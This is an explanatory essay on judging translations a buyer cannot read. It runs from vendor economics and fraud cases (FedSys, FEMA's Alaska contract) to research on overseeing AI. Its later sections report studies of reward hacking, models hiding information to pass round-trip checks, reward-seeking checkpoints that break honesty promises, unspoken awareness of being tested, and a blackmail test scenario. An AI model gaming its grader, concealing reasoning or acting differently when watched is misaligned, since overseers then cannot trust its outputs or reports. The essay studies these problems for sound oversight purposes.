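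With software, a vendor can do this on a larger scale by generating many versions of each passage, scoring them all and delivering the one with the highest score. Suppose it generates 20 versions, and each score equals the version's true quality plus a random error. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will be about 13 points above average, but that version's true quality will be only about 7 points above average. If the standard deviation of quality is only 1 point, the highest score will still be about 10 points above average, but the true quality will be less than half a point above. And if the software can't detect a missing "ei", choosing by score won't make that error less likely.

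*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic scores may favor systems that use similar scores to choose among candidate translations. WMT therefore based its official ranking on human evaluation. A manufacturer with no Finnish speakers can't as easily correct its ranking of vendors this way.

Developers can also train a translation model directly to raise the score. The model may then learn to exploit any fault in the scoring, which researchers call *reward hacking*. This has become enough of a problem in translation that a leading conference in 2026 included a paper on reducing it, which *In the Blind* (2026) cites. Something similar can easily happen without any bad intent, as it did with Oksanen's back-translator. Selecting the version whose English most resembled the manual was standard practice, and it rewarded the model for concealing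 errors.

The company that makes a translation system may also supply the method used to evaluate it. Tencent reports that its new model cut the share of texts with mistranslations by 43% and the share with omissions or additions by 74%. It analyzed the errors with TransRubric, and it wanted an evaluation method that could guide the model's development as well as measure progress. The improvement may be real, but a buyer should want it confirmed by an evaluation method that wasn't used to build the model.

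An AI judge may also favor translations produced by its own model or a related one. For its main comparison of translation systems, Tencent averaged the scores of two judges, one of them DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself, in the mode where it reasons before answering, had the highest average score. A judge built on an OpenAI model ranked the same translations fourth, behind those of Claude, GPT-6.1 and Kimi. The choice of judge can therefore change which system ranks first, though this doesn't prove favoritism, because the two judges also worked differently.

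The buyer can make the scores harder to game by not telling the vendor which software it uses, and by choosing a judge from a different company than the model that produced the translation. The buyer can also test the judge with planted errors, as it would test a human reviewer. If the judge gives safety instructions the same score with and without their "ei", the buyer should not use it to check them, however well it did at WMT.

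## Choosing the vendor: references, certificates, test pieces and reputation

The manufacturer has to choose a vendor before there is any Finnish text to check. A good choice would save it much of the checking later. But it cannot read the candidates' Finnish translations, so it has to judge the vendors by their prices, certificates, references, reputation and a short test piece.

### How bad translators can drive out good ones

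In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to show how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Pym, Orrego-Carmona and Torres-Simón (2016) apply his argument to translation in *Status and technology in the professionalisation of translators*. A buyer who can't read the translation is arguably worse off than a car buyer, who soon discovers a bad car by driving it.

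Suppose a good Finnish manual is worth €10,000 to the manufacturer and a bad one €4,000. A good translator will not do the job for less than €8,000, because careful work takes weeks. A bad translator, who runs the English through a free translation engine and tidies up the result, will do it for €3,000. If the manufacturer could tell them apart, it would pay the good translator between €8,000 and €10,000, and both would gain.

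The manufacturer can't tell good translators from bad ones, so it offers what an average translation is worth. If half the translators are good, that is €7,000, which the good ones turn down. Once buyers realize that only bad translators are left, they will pay no more than €4,000. The good translators lose work, and the manufacturer can't get the manual it wanted at any price it is willing to risk.

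Whether good translators stay depends on their initial share. If 80% of translators are good, an average translation is worth €8,800 and the good ones stay. If fewer than two thirds are good, the good ones leave.

*The Status of the Translation Profession in the European Union* (Pym, Grin and colleagues, 2012) presents a more elaborate model, also with invented numbers. All translators in the model are paid 38, but good ones would be paid 44 if buyers could recognize them. Translators with regular clients who already trust them do better in real markets than in Akerlof's model. That trust does not help a translator who is new to the market or a manufacturer ordering its first Finnish manual.

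Palmer (2026), in *Beyond words*, an article for Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting, describes research at the University of Surrey on how translation companies sell their services. The companies think that clients often can't see what they would gain from a better service and suspect that a company recommending one is just trying to sell them more, so clients choose by price. Palmer sees a risk that *post-editing*, in which a translator corrects machine output, will push out more careful work. If the fee covers less time than the job takes, the post-editor has to work at a loss or work less carefully.

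This evidence comes largely from companies that sell the more expensive services. Some of their clients may have correctly decided that machine translation was good enough for them.

### What makes a certificate informative

Good translators would stay in the market if they could prove that they were good. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence analyzed this kind of proof, which he called *signalling*. A buyer can learn something from a certificate only if bad translators find it harder to get than good ones do.

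Suppose a demanding exam costs a good translator €1,000 per manual in fees and study, spread over several years of work. A bad translator would need so much more study that the cost would be €7,000 per manual. Compare that with an easy certificate that costs everyone €200:

| Situation | Good translator's profit per manual | Bad translator's profit per manual |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate, price €7,000 | −€1,000 | €4,000 |
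| Hard certificate, price €10,000 with it and €4,000 without | €1,000 with it | €0 with it, €1,000 without |
| Easy certificate that everyone has, price €7,000 | −€1,200 | €3,800 |

Bad translators are better off without the hard certificate, so the manufacturer can assume that a certified translator is good and pay them the full value of a good manual. The easy certificate doesn't help the manufacturer tell good translators from bad ones, and it leaves the good translators €200 worse off.

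In one case of Pym and Grin's model, translators pay for certificates, so good translators will no longer accept less than 40. But there are so many certificates, good and worthless, that buyers ignore them all. The price settles at 27, so only bad translators remain. Pym and Grin call this conclusion extreme, and it depends on numbers they chose, but it shows that more certificates can make a market worse.

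Some translation certificates are easy to get. In 2011 the Global Translation Institute offered the title "Certified Translation Professional" for $227 per language pair. It certified people in 22 pairs, although it presented its trainers as experts in only five. Pym and colleagues could not tell whether, or how far, its online exam tested language skills.

### Certificates in Europe and Australia

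Almost anyone in Europe could work as a translator when Pym, Grin and colleagues surveyed the market. Slovakia had made translation a licensed trade in 2007, though translators had several ways around the rule. The EU countries had about 103 associations of translators and interpreters, with very different conditions for joining. Employers therefore relied on experience or their own recruitment tests rather than degrees or memberships.

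Members of the Société Française des Traducteurs, the French translators' association, charged about 9% more per hour than non-members with similar experience, education and languages. This doesn't prove that clients paid more because of the membership, since translators who already earned more may have been more likely to join.

Australia is a better place to test whether certificates can keep good translators in the market, because it has perhaps the most developed certification system in the world. But in a government survey of more than 2,000 translators and interpreters, nearly a third of those who answered the question said they were likely to leave the profession. Pym and other researchers used survey data and interviews with 35 people involved in the market to ask whether certification had stabilized it. They looked at five possible causes of trouble: too many certified people, low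 pay, deceptive business practices, public distrust of professionals, and uncertified community members doing the work. They concluded that these may combine to push the market down and that no certification system could be expected to counter them all.

The figure of "nearly a third" probably overstates the problem. Macreadie and Pym point out in *Why interpreters and translators say they are likely to leave the sector* that 40% of respondents skipped the question and that some who answered it were retiring. They get about 16% when they count everyone in the survey and leave out the retirements, which is in the usual range for nurses and teachers. That may be too low, since it treats people who didn't answer as staying. The people most likely to leave had five to fifteen years of experience, which fits Akerlof's theory, but the survey did not measure how well they translated. Some respondents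 complained of undercutting by agencies and of faked credentials, particularly in Chinese.

Certification gives buyers less assurance when the language is rare. NAATI, the Australian certifying body, can grant a "Recognised Practising" credential on evidence of work as a translator when no test exists in the language. This may be the best anyone can do, but the people who vouch for the translator's work may be earlier clients who couldn't read it.

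### Certificates for a process

A vendor may also hold a certificate for the way it works. EN 15038, the European standard that came before ISO 17100, set out the steps of a translation job and the qualifications a translator needed. Either a degree in translation or five years of documented professional experience was enough. An auditor who doesn't know the languages involved can still confirm that an agency has a revision procedure and keeps its translators' diplomas on file.

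Such a certificate helps buyers avoid disorganized agencies, since an agency with a working procedure is less likely to lose a chapter or send the Estonian file to the wrong country. But the auditor has not seen the hay rake manual, which was written after the audit, and the agency can complete every step on paper while the reviser spends only ten minutes on 200 pages.

A stamp on the translation itself also doesn't necessarily mean that someone has compared it with the original, though a buyer may assume so. In some European countries, including Greece and Hungary, a notary or similar official must certify translations of official documents. The notary may ask about the translator's qualifications, but the system formally requires only the certification.

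For the Finnish manual, the manufacturer should ask which languages a certificate covers, whether an examiner marked a translation in that language pair, and whether the person who passed will do this job. Many certificates that look good on a website will fall short on at least one of these points.

### References from clients who cannot read the work

Vendors are usually happy to supply references. If the manufacturer calls three former clients, all three may honestly praise the vendor's friendly staff, punctual delivery and correct invoices without knowing whether the translations were accurate.

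Suppose a vendor has delivered bad translations to 40 clients who cannot read them, and only one client in ten finds out. The other 36 would still recommend the vendor, which needs only three references. Even if 35 had found out, the vendor could name the other five.

The online marketplace ProZ.com, which had 687,530 registered users in 2014, lets translators choose whether a client's comment appears on their profile. It also ranked paying members above non-paying ones, regardless of expertise. Pym and colleagues still think that ProZ's combination of signals worked fairly well, partly because translators earned points by answering one another's questions about terminology. People who knew the languages saw those answers, so a bad translator would have struggled to earn points.

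References are more useful if the manufacturer asks for the last ten clients who ordered Finnish translations from the vendor and picks three itself. It should then ask each one whether a Finnish speaker has used the text and what that person thought of it. One complaint from a dealer in Finland that the vendor dealt with quickly is better evidence than praise from three clients who never read the translation.

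### Test pieces and substitute translators

The manufacturer could also send 300 words of the manual to five agencies and have a Finnish linguist rank the results. This at least produces evidence about a translation. But every agency knows the piece is a test, so it can have its best translator spend a day on it and a colleague revise it, then give the 50,000 words to someone cheaper. AI developers have a similar problem with models that behave differently when tested.

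The agency can do this without lying, since its best translator may be busy when the real job arrives. The manufacturer can require the contract to name the translator and forbid substitution without its consent. It can also replace the test with a small paid job, such as a leaflet, that the agency has no reason to treat as special. When the manual arrives, the linguist who judged the test piece can read a few random pages and say whether they look like the work of the same person.

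The US Army encountered an extreme case of substitution when it needed interpreters for its war in Afghanistan. Its contractor Mission Essential Personnel hired a company called FedSys to recruit speakers of Dari and Pashto. According to a charging document from the US Department of Justice, there was a sensible safeguard: a company that had no part in the recruiting tested each candidate's languages in a telephone interview.

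According to *Former Subcontractor Supporting U.S. Army in Afghanistan Agrees to Forfeit*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, the government alleged that FedSys staff put forward candidates who did not meet the minimum language standard and had other people take their tests. The tests were done by telephone, so the testers could hear how well a person spoke but could not tell who it was. Investigators linked 14 recruiters, two managers and 43 candidates to the scheme. Five people pleaded guilty. FedSys later settled a civil lawsuit by forfeiting $3,469,882.50, without any finding of liability.

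Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that one recruiter admitted a nephew had taken interviews for weak candidates. Recruiters received bonuses of $250 to $2,500 for successful candidates, so they profited even when a stand-in had passed the test. The fraud came under suspicion when too many people who had supposedly passed the first test failed later ones. An unannounced second test with an identity check is much harder to cheat on.

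The prosecutions also show how hard it is to prove such fraud afterwards. In 2021 Judge Leonie Brinkema dismissed charges against six other recruiters, saying that too much time had passed for them to defend themselves. The company's email server and full test records no longer existed. The evidence against one man included an email in which he told a candidate that he would find someone to "take your test". His lawyers replied that the Dari word translated as "take" can also mean "administer". Weeks before the trial, the prosecutors still had no certified translations of the emails. Stars and Stripes reported that they could not bring the charges again, but an update to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Language Recruiters Indicted for Recruiting Unqualified Linguists* describes the dismissal as "without prejudice", which would allow them to do so.

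### Stolen names

A vendor with no translation skills can apply with someone else's CV. The scammers that Pym, Orrego-Carmona and Torres-Simón studied took a real translator's CV, replaced the email address and sometimes the name, and applied for work. They then delivered unedited machine translation. By April 2014 the Translator Scammers Directory, a website run by people trying to expose the scammers, had published 5,408 of the scammers' email addresses. One company told the directory that eight of the ten CVs it had received in a day were fake.

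The forgers could copy a hard-won certificate as easily as a worthless one. In one case they put a new name on a certificate from the American Translators Association. The new name was missing from the association's online directory, which exposed the forgery. References were harder to check. Five of 13 fake CVs listed false previous employers, usually multinationals so large that nobody could find out whether a particular translator had worked for them.

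Some scammers were careless. One claimed to belong to the "Chattered Institute of Linguists", and another claimed a doctorate in nuclear physics from MIT but offered to translate for five cents a word. A language model can now remove such mistakes from an application in seconds. The remaining defence is to find the real translator in the association's directory and email the address listed there instead of the one on the CV. If the buyer uses an agency, the agency has to make this check, and the buyer may never learn the translator's name.

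### The FEMA contract

Accent on Languages, the vendor FEMA hired for Alaskan translations after the 2022 storm, had passed almost every test that a busy agency is likely to apply. According to High Country News, the company had received more than a million dollars in federal contracts over two decades and already worked for the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department. Its website claimed a 100% customer satisfaction rate. But Alaska Public Media's *FEMA under investigation after 'unintelligible' Merbok relief information was sent* reports that the company had no record of work in Alaska's Indigenous languages, so its twenty years of contracts in other languages could not show that it knew anyone who wrote Yup'ik.

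FEMA's spokeswoman, Sharon Sanders, knew that the languages were uncommon and feared delays. The texts were up to two weeks late, and although they looked odd, nobody at the agency stopped them.

Alaskans who could read the languages, such as Julia Jimmie, a translator at the radio station KYUK, quickly saw that the texts were wrong. Tara Sweeney, a former federal official whose great-grandfather developed the Iñupiaq alphabet, noticed that the Iñupiaq used the letter "e", which that alphabet doesn't have. *'Your husband is a polar bear, skinny'* (Thiessen, 2023) quotes more of the results, including the sentence in its title. The apparent source was a 2011 edition of the Russian folklore texts, publicly available on the Alaska Native Language Center's website.

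KYUK first reported that FEMA had paid the company $27,800, the amount listed in a government database. The company later said that the contract had expired before FEMA paid the full amount, and that it had received $5,116.41 for work in several languages, including the $3,385.13 it refunded. High Country News calls this the first such refund in FEMA's history, which suggests either that FEMA's other translations were fine or that few people had checked them.

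The errors seem to have done applicants little harm. FEMA said that nobody was denied aid because of them. People could also apply in person or by telephone, and many residents could manage with the English. But for Sweeney, whose mother had been beaten at school for speaking her language, the point was that the federal government had once tried to suppress these languages and was now distributing nonsense labeled as those languages.

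Accent on Languages kept winning FEMA contracts while the agency was under pressure. FEMA said in January 2023 that it was no longer working with the company. Later that year, Alaska Public Media found that FEMA had opened nearly $480,000 in contracts with the company since the previous September, not counting the one it had ended. That was about 140 times the refund. Some of these contracts may have predated the scandal, it was unclear how much FEMA had paid, and the company may have done good work in Spanish. Still, the company had sold FEMA folklore as disaster advice and remained under contract for more work than before.

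### The inquiry and the next storm

In a September 2023 memo that cited KYUK's reporting, the Department of Homeland Security's civil rights office told FEMA that it was investigating how the agency had dealt with Alaska Native communities after the storm. The office wanted to know whether the problems were systemic and whether FEMA had broken any laws or its own rules.

Accent on Languages said it had overhauled how it vetted translators and would require them to sign affidavits and a code of ethics. These measures may help, but a translator willing to copy phrases from a folklore collection would presumably also sign an affidavit, and a buyer who does not know Yup'ik can check the new measures no better than they could check the original translations.

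FEMA's own changes were more useful. The agency told High Country News in 2025 that it now requires a second review and uses only Alaska-based vendors for Alaska Native languages. A vendor based in Alaska isn't necessarily good at Yup'ik, but it is likely to meet people who have read its work, which probably has more effect than a code of ethics.

The policy was tested in October 2025, when the remnants of Typhoon Halong displaced more than 1,500 people in the same region. The day before the federal disaster declaration, a Minneapolis company called Prisma International advertised for translators of Yup'ik, Iñupiaq and other Alaska Native languages. It had contracted with FEMA more than 30 times, and its website described tools that "combine AI and human expertise". Several Yup'ik speakers said a representative had contacted them and called Prisma a FEMA contractor.

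FEMA would not say whether it planned to use Prisma in Alaska, and did not directly answer questions about its AI policy. Prisma did not respond. There is no evidence that Prisma translated anything for FEMA there, or that its work would have been bad. Its website says clients can choose to use only human translators, and the job advertisement mentioned a computer-assisted translation tool, which can do little more than reuse earlier translations. Jimmie, who was among those contacted, doubted that AI could handle a language as complex as Yup'ik. She thinks a Yup'ik translator has to understand the subject to build the words. Other people worried about who would own the language data.

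An agency that can't read Yup'ik also can't tell from the text whether a person or a machine translated it. KYUK's *Halong highlights questions around use of AI for translating Indigenous languages* advises local people to compare information that might come from AI with what people in their community tell them. This is sound advice for readers with a neighbor to ask, but it leaves the checking to people who have just lost their homes rather than to the agency that paid for the translation.

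Another agency, the Election Assistance Commission, had the same problem as FEMA. High Country News found that a voter registration form that was supposed to be in Central Yup'ik was actually in Siberian Yupik, which has about a tenth as many speakers.

### When reputation works

An economist might reply that this underrates reputation. A vendor that cheats may get away with it once, but its clients will eventually find out, stop ordering and warn others. A vendor that values their future business will therefore do good work even when nobody is checking.

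The argument holds only if the vendor expects enough future work from the client and a bad translation is likely enough to be discovered. Using the earlier figures, suppose the manufacturer pays €9,000 for a manual. A good vendor with costs of €8,000 makes €1,000, but could save €5,000 by delivering a bad translation. If it expects to translate another 20 manuals for this client, it has €20,000 of future profit to lose, so cheating is profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 25%. If the client will never order again, cheating is profitable whatever the chance of discovery.

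Volunteer subtitling seems to offer nearly ideal conditions for reputation to work. The Spanish-language groups that Pym, Orrego-Carmona and Torres-Simón studied had more than half a million registered members each. The people who choose a group's subtitles also read them, and they come back every week for the next episode. The groups developed strict internal ranks to protect their reputations. One required a volunteer to translate parts of twenty episodes before joining its translation team, and to revise six full seasons before becoming an official reviser.

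With the hay rake manual, by contrast, the manufacturer chooses the vendor and Finnish farmers read the translation. A farmer who finds it clumsy may complain to the dealer, who may not pass the complaint on to the manufacturer. Readers also complain only about errors they notice, so a missing "ei" ("not") could injure someone before anyone reports it.

The manufacturer can make complaints easier by printing an address for them in the manual and calling the dealer in Tampere once a season. It can also check a sample. The 10% sample discussed earlier has about a 65% chance of catching at least one of the ten dangerous errors, and a 25% chance is enough to deter a vendor that wants the next 20 jobs. Checking a sample may therefore keep a vendor honest even if the sample is too small to show that a manual is free of dangerous errors.

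This works only if the manufacturer drops a vendor when it finds a serious error, and it will drop some good vendors too. The careful vendor with two faulty pages would fail such a check about one time in five. FEMA's later contracts suggest that large buyers often keep the vendor, perhaps because the people who hear the complaints don't place the orders. A vendor can also start again under a new name, and those with the worst reputations have the least to lose by doing so.

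### Refunds and liability

A buyer who cannot inspect a translation might instead require the vendor to pay a penalty if it turns out to be bad, most simply a refund. If a bad translation has a 10% chance of being discovered, a vendor that saves €5,000 by cheating on a €9,000 job faces an expected refund of only €900. The penalty would have to exceed €50,000, more than five times the price, to deter the vendor by money alone.

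Few small vendors could pay that, and many would not sign such a contract. Those that signed would have to charge honest clients for the risk. The manufacturer would also have to prove the error, which would require a Finnish linguist anyway. After an accident, it might have to prove that the operator had read the sentence, and compensation would not undo the injury to the operator's hand.

AI makes it harder to know whom to hold responsible for translation errors. AUSIT (2025), the Australian association of translators and interpreters, notes that human translators are liable for their errors, while liability for errors made by AI tools is unclear. It adds that most Australian government agencies consider this risk unacceptable. A buyer can reduce the risk by making the vendor responsible for the delivered text, however it was produced.

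Buyers can withhold payment more easily than they can recover it. Mission Essential withheld $3.47 million from FedSys when it ended their contract in 2012, and FedSys eventually forfeited that money. The manufacturer could likewise hold back a third of the fee until Finnish dealers have used the manual for a season. An honest vendor will want protection against a client who invents defects to avoid paying, so the contract should name an independent linguist to settle disputes.

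A guarantee can also help the manufacturer choose between vendors, for the reason Spence gave. Suppose the manufacturer asks both vendors to promise to pay €20,000 if a serious error comes to light within two years. If the chance of that is 5% for a careful vendor and 30% for a careless one, the promise costs the careful vendor €1,000 on average and the careless one €6,000, so the careless one should be reluctant to make it. But if nobody who reads Finnish ever checks the manual, the promise costs both of them almost nothing, and the careless vendor can guarantee 100% satisfaction as cheaply as the careful one.

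## Overseeing AI whose work the overseer cannot judge

The hay rake manufacturer can always hire someone who reads Finnish. In 2020 the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered what to do when there is nobody to hire. He used translation as an example to ask how people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do.

### A language with no translators

Suppose there is plenty of text in English and plenty in Klingon, an alien language, but no translations between them and nobody who knows both. A developer trains a language model on the mixture. The model learns to write both languages fluently, so it has presumably learned a lot about what Klingon words mean. The developer wants to extract this knowledge and find out where it is incomplete. A good answer about one word might be that it refers to a small animal, perhaps something like a frog, but that the meaning is uncertain.

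Methods for learning to translate without matched texts already existed, but Christiano did not think they solved the problem. They did not show which parts of a translation were doubtful, and there was no particular reason to think they used everything the model had learned.

Developers usually improve a model's answers by having people compare them and then training the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. But someone who knows no Klingon can't tell which of two English translations is closer to the Klingon original. They will probably pick the one that reads better, so the training would improve fluency but do little for accuracy.

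Another proposal, debate, has two models argue opposing sides in front of a human judge. Suppose one model claims that "qapla" means "great success" and the other that it means "minor success". They could point to sentences containing the word, but each sentence is weak evidence, so the judge would have to weigh many of them. The models would also have to agree on what the rest of each sentence means. They may not even be able to find the evidence. People who speak Spanish know what its words mean without remembering where they learned them, and a language model could likewise be unable to identify the text it learned a word from.

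Christiano expected this to happen wherever a model learns intuitions from data. If a model recommends a business plan that the owner cannot judge, the owner can ignore it and perhaps fall behind competitors, or follow it and see whether it makes money. But a system that developers judge only by measured results may learn to produce good measurements instead of good results. The manufacturer would run a similar risk if it judged its vendors by the number of complaints from Finland.

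Christiano's answer, which he offered as a hope rather than a worked-out plan, was to train a second model to explain Klingon phrases. A person would use the explanations to guess the next word in a Klingon text, and training would reward this helper when the guesses improved. People could then use the helper to judge translations. But a false explanation can also lead to a right guess. If the text is a list of fruit and the next word is "pineapple", the helper could falsely describe the passage as being about a spiky fruit people put on pizza.

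### Experiments with an expert in reserve

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, proposed practicing this kind of oversight on existing models. Her main example was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. OpenAI had trained it on a great deal of medical text, but it tended to answer health questions like a random person on the internet.

The proposal also uses translation as an example, but with English and French. Researchers first train a model with help from people fluent in both languages. They then try to do equally well with help from people fluent in one language who know little or nothing of the other. These people can use a dictionary, software that explains difficult terms, or a procedure for splitting up the work.

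Cotra calls this "sandwiching", because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. The bilingual people can judge whether the others succeeded, much as a linguist's list of planted errors can be used to check a reviewer's work. Tests on French can identify methods that are hardly worth trying on Klingon, but a method that passes them might still fail on Klingon without anyone noticing.

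Other researchers have used a weaker AI model to stand in for the people who know less. In these "weak-to-strong" experiments, a small model answers a set of questions, making some mistakes, and the researchers train a larger model on its answers. In earlier work, the larger model became more accurate than the small one. To find out why, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied 180 training runs with 12 pairs of models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two models' answers had differed more. Goel and colleagues think this is because each model knows things the other doesn't, so the larger one can learn from the small one's answers without losing what it already knew.

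That is mildly encouraging for a manufacturer that knows hay rakes but no Finnish, because it suggests that an overseer can help by knowing different things. But the researchers could measure the improvement only because they had the correct answers.

### Round trips through a model's internal activity

Overseers mostly judge AI systems by their answers and by the reasoning many models write out before answering. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worry that this will become less reliable because more capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

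Researchers can look inside the model instead. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*, which people can't read. Describing an activation in English resembles translating from an unknown language. Anthropic explains that nobody can check such a description directly, because nobody knows what the activation means.

Anthropic's researchers check it with a form of back-translation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewarded the first copy when the reconstruction was close to the original. The researchers measured success like this:

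> share explained = 1 − reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation

A share of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. Initial training on ordinary summaries of texts brought the two copies' share to between 0.3 and 0.4. Training on round trips then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Rewarding a successful round trip is risky because the system can learn to conceal errors, as Oksanen's back-translator did. In 2017 researchers found a similar problem in a network trained to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. The network hid details of the photographs in the maps, too faintly for people to see, so the reconstructed photographs contained details that the maps did not visibly show.

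Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions for hidden codes by paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French, then reconstructing the activation from the altered version. If the first copy had used a code based on particular words or their order, these changes should have ruined the reconstruction, but they made it only slightly worse. The difference did not grow during training.

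A buyer of translations could use this test by having someone who reads only Finnish restate part of the manual in other words before the back-translator sees it. That reader probably could not accurately restate a word-for-word translation that makes sense only to people who know English.

The descriptions also contained many false details. One wrongly stated that a text on Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle. Statements about a text's general theme were more often right, as were statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring words. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the round-trip reconstructions improved.

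The researchers also deleted single statements from the descriptions. Deleting a true statement damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to show whether any particular statement was true. Round trips through translation engines are similarly weak evidence of whether a single sentence was translated well. The researchers could check only statements about the text given to the model, because nobody can look up whether a statement about the model's plans or suspicions is true.

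Researchers can test descriptions of a model's internal activity by experiment. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme for "grab it", the description suggested that it was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's internal activity. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the change worked only about half the time. The researchers were judging the description by what happened when it was used, as the sergeants judged a translation by watching Vietnamese crews adjust a helicopter engine.

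The descriptions also help researchers decide where to look. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker before there was any plausible sign that the user was one. The researchers then searched the training data and found the probable cause. In some examples, the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

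Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, replaces the descriptions with example texts, written by software, that should produce a given pattern of activity in the model. These are easier to check because anyone with access to the model can run the texts through it and measure whether the pattern appears. In Feng's tests, the examples reproduced new patterns better than the descriptions did. However, a person still has to work out what the examples have in common, and may get that wrong.

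### Judges that make the same mistakes

An overseer who can't judge an AI system's work may ask a second AI system to do it. Two human reviewers who miss the same errors are worth little more than one, and the same applies here. Goel and colleagues start from an existing measure of how far two models' errors overlap:

> error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

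Two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

That means both models are wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%, and the second model is also wrong on 55% of the questions the first gets wrong, instead of 10%. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for the models' confidence and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

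Nine models then judged whether 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions were correct, without seeing the right answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%. So the judge accepted a larger share of the weaker model's answers, and it accepted far more from both models than their multiple-choice scores would suggest.

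All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, regardless of which company had made them. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. It is therefore sensible, but not enough, for a buyer of machine translation to choose a judge from a different company than the translation system. The overseer also has to test whether the judge and the system make the same mistakes, using questions with known answers.

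The models in this experiment are old, and the more capable judges paid more attention to accuracy. But Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, a second AI judge has become more competent but less independent.

### Working for the grader

Developers often train a model with an automatic *grader*, which scores the model's output. The model may learn to do what the developer wants, or it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. Both look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. A team from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research calls the second tendency *reward-seeking* and has found a way to tell the two apart (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

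Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on its own set of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and in the other set these preferences are reversed. The documents leave out how AI models behave so that the copies have no behavior to imitate. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. If each tends to write in the style that its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader.

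The documents must describe two parties who disagree. An earlier version described only one party's preferences, and the method failed. The researchers had trained one test model to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that EU law required a certain style of code, the model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with EU law, so it adopted the style.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of its training. In one test the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. This is how often it did so:

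| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise are higher when the grader rewards finishing the task, by a factor of about 2 for the early version and about 68 for the late version. An overseer who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that training had made the model more honest.

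These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe a model that the public used. The documents may also have made the model more honest in general, because they discuss honesty so much. The trend towards the grader appeared on some but not all of the other tasks. In a separate experiment, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

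Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but included a line in its instructions showing that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in descriptions of its internal activity. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and fed the difference back into the model, it gave odd numbers more often.

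Developers who catch a model misbehaving usually train it to stop. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model may learn only what the grader penalizes in that situation. Similarly, a vendor who discovers that the buyer's engineer reads the first chapter may take care only with that chapter.

### Tests that look like tests

Unlike a vendor given a test piece, an AI model has to infer from a task's contents that it is a test, but many tests are easy to recognize. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which a model called a choice between the grader and users a trap in its written reasoning, then sided with the users. Stating the grader's preferences openly in the test would have invited the same suspicion, which is one reason the researchers put those preferences into training documents.

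When a model writes that it suspects a test, overseers at least know that the result is doubtful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for suspicions that models did not write down. One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its internal activity included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

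The researchers repeated this with 16 sets of test questions. They described the model's activity at 50 random points in each response, and counted the response as showing awareness of a test if any description mentioned one. In 10 of the 16 sets, more than 5% of responses met this criterion. In 7 of those 10, the model had never mentioned a test in writing. For comparison, the researchers examined 50 programming sessions from ordinary use inside Anthropic. Two met the criterion, and both were about designing tests.

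These percentages are not the chance that the model recognized a test. Checking more points in each response would have produced higher figures, and in the blackmail test the method found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing. The method works better for comparing tests. The researchers made 11 sets of questions more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. Signs of awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11 sets, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

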